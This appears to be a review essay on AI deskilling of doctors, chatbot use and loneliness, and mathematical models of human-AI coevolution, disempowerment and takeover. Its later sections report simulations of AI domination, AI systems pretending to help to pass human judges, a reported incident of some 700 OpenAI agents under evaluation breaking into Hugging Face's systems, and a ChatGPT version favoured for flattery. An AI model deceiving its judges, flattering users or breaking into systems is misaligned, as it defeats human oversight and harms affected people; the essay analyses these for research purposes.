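*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics also find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas per examination or advanced adenomas. The first result is weak support for their objection. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20 per cent, which is close to the fall of about 21 per cent in the main detection rate, but the count varies more from patient to patient and so gives a less certain answer. The second result is stronger support, because the figure for advanced adenomas hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If the doctors did become less observant,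 the results show no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, though there were so few of these that the study could easily have failed to detect a modest change.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 22.4 per cent without it in the same months. The rate with AI was still lower than their rate before the program arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing AI with unaided doctors may exaggerate its benefit if those doctors have already come to rely on it. That is possible, but a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the lower rates on both kinds of day.

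### How good joint results can hide a loss

In the Polish clinics, the combined performance of doctor and program was too low to hide much of any decline in the doctors' own skill. Elsewhere it could be high enough. Suppose that 100 patients each have an adenoma and that a doctor working alone finds 80 of them. If a program independently marks 75 per cent of adenomas and the doctor accepts every correct mark, the program adds 15 of the 20 that the doctor would have missed, and together they find 95.

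If the doctor grows less watchful and would find only 60 alone, the pair misses a quarter of the other 40 and finds 90. The doctor's result has dropped by 20 points, but the pair's has dropped by only 5. A hospital that tracks only the joint result sees 90, still well above the 80 it had before it bought the program, and has no reason to act. The loss appears when the program fails and the doctor finds only 60, much as Ashby's joined magnets became unstable only when he removed the glass fibre. To detect such a loss early, the hospital has to switch the program off from time to time and count how many the doctor finds alone.

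*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a year-long study of staff in a cancer clinic. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who plan radiation doses, said they had become slower and less proficient at making plans by hand. Results still looked fine, and an administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" Not everyone reported a decline, and some staff had their own routines for staying in practice. The reported declines are a few people's impressions of their own skill, and no measurement confirmed them.

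*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a medical journal, describes a study with the opposite result. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and found that detection rates without AI did not fall after the centre introduced it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even with the program off, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. The result calls for some caution because the research team included developers of the AI system, but the study lasted far longer than the Polish one. Together, the two studies suggest that doctors who use AI for this work may lose unaided skill, but not inevitably.

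Controlled experiments can rule out a change in workload as the cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of them with arithmetic and reading tasks. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This is much better evidence of causation than the Polish study, but it concerns a different effect. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so the participants had more likely lost patience than ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly argues that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill, and cites another experiment that found no decline once the assistance ended.

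The clinics had experienced doctors and real patients, but nobody could hold the waiting list constant. In the experiments, researchers controlled all the relevant conditions for only 15 minutes, which is too short for a professional skill to decay.

### Following users over time

Studies of users' wellbeing have difficulty separating cause from effect, because lonely people may seek out chatbots and chatbots may also make people lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. However, a bereavement or a move to a new city could both increase someone's use of the service and reduce their contact with people.

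Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults from an earlier experiment. Some of them had used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes every day for five weeks, and had grown more attached to it but reported no measurable increase in dependence. A year later, people who had expressed stronger motives for using AI, whether practical or social, reported more *problematic use*, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with the rest of their lives. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often people used it. If that holds up, a developer that monitors only the amount of use will miss much of the problem. But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem from the start.

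Other results are neutral or favourable. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which chatbots that sought a relationship with the user made people feel slightly better in the moment than chatbots that avoided one. The effects of the two kinds on emotional health differed by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which college students who used a companion designed for wellbeing ended up better off than students without it. A companion built for that purpose may well do more good than a general chatbot.

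In the strongest of the 2026 studies, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company. The study was an experiment, but it took place in participants' ordinary lives.

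Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. This effect is small, equivalent to moving an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. They did not spend significantly more time socializing on average, although the gap between the groups widened over time. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood, general wellbeing or hours worked.

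Some participants explained that they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Their usual reliance on ChatGPT could have deprived them of these conversations even if all its answers were good. A user who gets a good recipe gives it a thumbs-up, but the developer's data doesn't show that the user would otherwise have called a sister.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone could use AI again. The fourteen-day group said they were using it less than the others, but usage records from some participants showed no significant difference. One explanation is that a break moves a person from one settled routine to another, and restoring access does not bring the old routine back. Two weeks is too short to know whether the new routine lasts.

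The study has weaknesses that randomization doesn't remove. Participants knew which group they were in, and they rated their own loneliness. Only 74 per cent of the one-day group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 86 per cent of the fourteen-day group. About a fifth of those who completed it in the fourteen-day group had used AI against the rules. All participants had agreed beforehand to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, an offer that the most dependent users would probably have refused. The study did not test whether anyone's skills had declined.

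The participants also gave up AI while the people around them kept it. They could turn to a sister who still knew the recipe and a colleague who still had ideas. If everyone they knew depended on the same systems, a person who stopped using AI might find fewer people able to help.

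## Mathematical models of long-run dependence between humans and AI

When everyone relies on the same AI systems, the terms one user reaches with a system matter less than which systems people collectively keep running. Several researchers have modelled this by replacing the person and the machine with two populations, all humans and all AI systems, and following them over generations. Nobody can observe those generations yet, so the models' conclusions are deductions, only as reliable as their assumptions.

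Settings also change differently in a population than in the homeostat, which discarded a bad setting and moved to the next one. A population contains many settings at once, in the form of AI systems with different training, and those that people or other systems copy more often become more common. Harm to people affects which systems become common only if it affects the copying. Ashby's veto applies to a whole system at rest, so it has little bearing on two populations that may grow or shrink forever.

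### Helping people as a form of insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when this kind of selection favours systems that benefit people. Their basic unit is an *instance*, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a *lineage*. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year.

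In each generation, an instance is either *self-directed* or *aligned*. A self-directed instance uses all its resources, such as the revenue it earns, to make more copies. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people. "Aligned" here describes only an instance's behaviour, although alignment usually refers to an AI system's goals.

Aligned instances therefore leave fewer copies in a normal generation. A healthier or richer humanity may support more AI, but that support also reaches lineages that contributed nothing. Alignment needs an advantage that only aligned instances receive, and in this model that advantage comes from breakdowns. In each generation, with probability p, a shock such as a fault in shared software or a failure of the energy supply hits all instances at once. People then restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed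 one with probability 1 − s, where s is their *targeting accuracy*. It is 1 if they always choose correctly and 0.5 if they choose at random.

Suppose p = 0.1, c = 0.2 and s = 1. A self-directed instance leaves 1.5 copies in a normal generation, and a restored instance leaves one after a shock. Over ten generations with one shock, a wholly self-directed lineage dies out, and a wholly aligned one grows about fivefold. A lineage with half its instances aligned loses half its members in the shock but still grows more than sevenfold. Selection therefore favours some alignment as insurance against shocks.

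If AI cannot restore itself and people help only after shocks, the aligned share that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1)

with f taken as 0 if the formula gives a negative number and as 1 if it gives more than 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the loss of that value when people restore self-directed instances by mistake. Setting f to zero gives the minimum targeting accuracy:

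((1 − p)c + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p)

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.2, this is 0.28/0.38, or about 0.74. If people choose correctly 70 per cent of the time, they do better than chance, but selection still favours no alignment. At 80 per cent, selection favours an aligned share of a fifth. Even perfect accuracy raises the share only to a half, because f cannot exceed p/c.

If breakdowns become rarer and p falls to 0.01, the minimum accuracy rises to about 0.95 and the aligned share cannot exceed 5 per cent. More reliable infrastructure would therefore weaken the incentive to help people.

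People can also reward aligned systems in normal times. If the reward adds a fraction B to an instance's usual number of copies, selection favours full alignment once (2s − 1)B is at least c. At 80 per cent accuracy, B would have to be at least a third. Customers pay for AI continually, so these rewards may well matter more than rescue after a disaster. Their effect still depends on accuracy, and people can reward the wrong thing, as they did when their thumbs-up ratings favoured a flattering version of ChatGPT.

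### How the protection weakens

An AI population that can partly restore itself needs the insurance less. If its capacity for restoration is a fraction h of what people can provide, the aligned share falls by a further (1 − p)h/(2s − 1). In the example, alignment disappears once h reaches about 0.13 with 80 per cent accuracy, or about 0.56 with perfect accuracy, so the incentive is gone before AI can match human repair work.

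A lineage can also use its resources to repair itself instead of serving people. At 80 per cent accuracy, each unit of resources used for alignment brings three units of restoration. If better technology made self-repair yield more than three units per unit of resources, the favoured aligned share would drop to zero at once, with no gradual decline as a warning.

Alignment can disappear even without new technology. Suppose people can supply only a fixed total amount of restoration, and h starts at 0.05, which gives an aligned share of 12.5 per cent. As instances multiply, each receives less human help on average, so h rises. The aligned share reaches zero before the AI population has tripled. If AI can keep growing without human help, the loss is permanent. Otherwise, later shocks may reduce its numbers enough for alignment to return. This dilution is more serious for some types of help than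 for others. One software patch can repair a million copies, as Lo and Zhao assume elsewhere in their analysis, but replacing burnt-out chips takes work on every machine.

People also have to find out which systems are helping. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check systems before restoring them and those who restore them blindly. If both groups benefit equally, the extra burden of checking puts the checkers at a disadvantage, and they die out. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. In the example, 47 per cent of people would have to target restoration perfectly before selection favoured any alignment.

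The model implausibly treats checking as an inherited trait, when people can set up an inspectorate and fund it through taxes. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on heredity. A hospital that tests an AI model thoroughly pays for the whole test, while every other hospital can use the result.

### Enough alignment for human survival

Selection can preserve some alignment and still leave too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow on its own, that aligned activity adds to this growth, and that self-directed activity reduces it. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. There is then a required aligned share, above which the human population keeps growing however abundant AI becomes. In their simulations this share is 0.32. With p = 0.1, c = 0.2 and no self-restoration, their formulas give three ranges:

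| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share that selection favours | Effect on people when AI is abundant |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.74 | None | Population declines |
| 0.74 to 0.86 | Up to 0.32 | Population declines |
| Above 0.86 | 0.32 to 0.50 | Population grows |

One simulation used an accuracy of 0.80, in the middle range, and the aligned share stayed at 0.20. As AI multiplied, the human population fell, which reduced people's capacity to restore AI. Each shock then destroyed more of the AI population until it collapsed, after which people recovered and AI began to grow again. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, an AI population that depends entirely on human restoration cannot drive humanity to extinction. The human population can still collapse repeatedly.

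When AI can restore itself, chance may decide the outcome. Two runs had the same settings and starting point, with human accuracy at 0.98. In one, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back long enough for people to multiply, which made their help more valuable and raised the aligned share above 0.32. In the other, there was only one shock in that generation, AI multiplied faster, and the human population fell towards zero. The aligned share passed 0.32 within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

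Population growth is also a low standard for success, one that domestic chickens meet. People could become more numerous while losing their income, their skills and any say in how they live, and this would count as coexistence in the model.

### Assumptions and unmeasured quantities

The 0.74 threshold follows rigorously from the model, but its inputs are illustrative. There is no measured value of p, because nobody has a record of failures that would eliminate every AI instance that is not restored. Nobody has measured people's targeting accuracy in the model's sense, AI's capacity to restore itself, or AI's effect on human population growth either.

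Lo and Zhao acknowledge this and tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered reasonable. With no self-restoration, the favoured aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4 per cent of combinations. When people also gave a normal-time reward of B = 0.20, this rose to 36.4 per cent. Both figures depend on the chosen ranges, so neither is a probability of human survival.

The insurance also requires instances of a lineage to behave differently from one another in the same generation. Copies of one model may tend to act alike, and if they all do, selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example, full alignment requires an accuracy of about 0.88. In practice, copies may act only partly alike. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company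 that hosts AI models.

Another difficulty is that much of the analysis assumes the AI population is always at the share that selection favours. In three simulated cases with fifty AI generations to each human one, the population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to that share. That is at least three centuries, and breakdowns, costs and human institutions seem unlikely to stay the same for so long.

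### When both sides climb the same hill

Other researchers ask whether a relationship that benefits both sides, which biologists call *mutualism*, is stable. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes people and AI systems by their physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and adds a variable for how far each AI system has developed. Mutual benefit raises these quantities, while governance and other restraints pull them back. If the restraints are strong enough, there is exactly one equilibrium and the system reaches it from any starting point.

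The proof is sound, but much of the result follows from how the model defines motion. Chakraborty defines a single score, J, which rises with safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and AI's freedom to develop, and falls with conflict. The variables then change in whatever way raises J fastest. In any such system, two variables must affect each other equally strongly and in the same direction. The model therefore can't describe a bird chasing a butterfly, because the bird gains from being closer and the butterfly from being further away. It also can't describe many relationships between unequal parties.

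Chakraborty also ran simulations with four variables, as illustrations rather than measurements of real societies. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination and 7 per cent to a state with little benefit. Because the outcome depended on the starting point, the theorem's condition cannot have held in these runs. Without governance, the system appeared to recover quickly from shocks, but it returned to a state of high conflict. Excessive governance prevented domination but also kept the benefits of coexistence low.

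Chakraborty finds conditions under which mutualism between humans and AI would last, assuming both already move towards a shared objective. Lo and Zhao ask whether selection would produce helpful behaviour without a shared objective.

### Being needed as a source of bargaining power

If AI needs people, they might keep favorable terms with it, whatever its goals are. Mohseni (2026) tests this idea in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, using a model in which people and AI divide a stock of resources. The AI acts as if it had its own goals and gives up resources only in exchange for something. In this model, dependence affects the terms a given AI will accept, rather than which kinds of AI become common.

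Suppose that AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's formula, people then need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them will concede at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without their cooperation. A deal that leaves people better off is therefore possible if the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output, but not if it would lose only 15 per cent. The AI's capability affects this condition only through its effect on how much the AI still needs people.

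People may not get a good deal from AI even when one is possible. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and by then people might have lost land or energy to AI. A strong AI can hold them close to that level. Competition among people also weakens their position. If several groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. This could happen even if AI could not do without human workers, because it could still replace any one group with another.

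People would also have leverage if they could penalize the AI, but this would protect them only while the penalties were large compared with what the AI could produce. Mohseni assumes that AI's need for people falls as its capability grows, and says that the model does not prove this. The assumption might fail if new kinds of human work keep appearing. Horses are a less encouraging precedent, because most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

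### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to economies, states and cultures. People influence these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. For example, shops sell coffee to people who can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their labour. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

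If AI did most of this work, wages would no longer give people much influence over what the economy produces. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that kept people in charge might lose to competitors that did not. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to replace, which would make replacement more likely. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. None of this requires an AI system to seek power. A strike or a shortage of workers plays the role of the homeostat's relay, and automation removes its effect.

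The argument is plausible but hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues observe, nobody has seen a society that doesn't rely on people. Labour's steady share of income shows that economies have needed workers, but not that this need is why institutions treat people well. States also support retired people whose labour they no longer use, although pensioners vote and have working relatives.

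*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while AI still needed people, people would keep much of their influence. This limits the forecast that AI will stop needing people, but not the claim about what would follow if it did.

Barnett (2024) raises a stronger objection, arguing that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get all it wants without taking anything people have. The disagreement then depends on whether AI would compete with people for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme outcome in which people cannot afford necessities. That outcome depends heavily on such competition. Barnett's objection does much less to rule out the milder outcome they also describe, in which people stay rich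 but lose their say over the economy.

### Predicting the other side

*Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* (Loewith, 2025) proposes that power in a relationship and the relationship's stability depend on how well each side predicts the other. People have generally been better at predicting their domesticated animals, crops and tools than these were at predicting people. AI may be the first thing people have made that predicts them better than they predict it.

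This is a hypothesis. Prediction alone doesn't give control. A prisoner can know the guard's rounds and still be locked in. In Chasnov's game, the machine that predicted people's reactions did worse than the one that found its rule by trial and error.

Prediction could still matter a great deal where people judge AI systems. Besides restoring systems, people can limit the copying of those they judge to be self-directed. In an example from Lo and Zhao, helping people reduces a system's copies by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces them by 15 per cent, and the judges are wrong one time in ten. Selection then favours real help only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. A smaller penalty favours systems that ignore people. A larger one favours pretenders, because judges sometimes punish real helpers by mistake, whereas the model assumes that pretenders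 always pass. If AI systems became better at predicting their judges, pretending would probably reduce their copies by less. If the reduction were 11 per cent instead of 15, no penalty would make selection favour real help.
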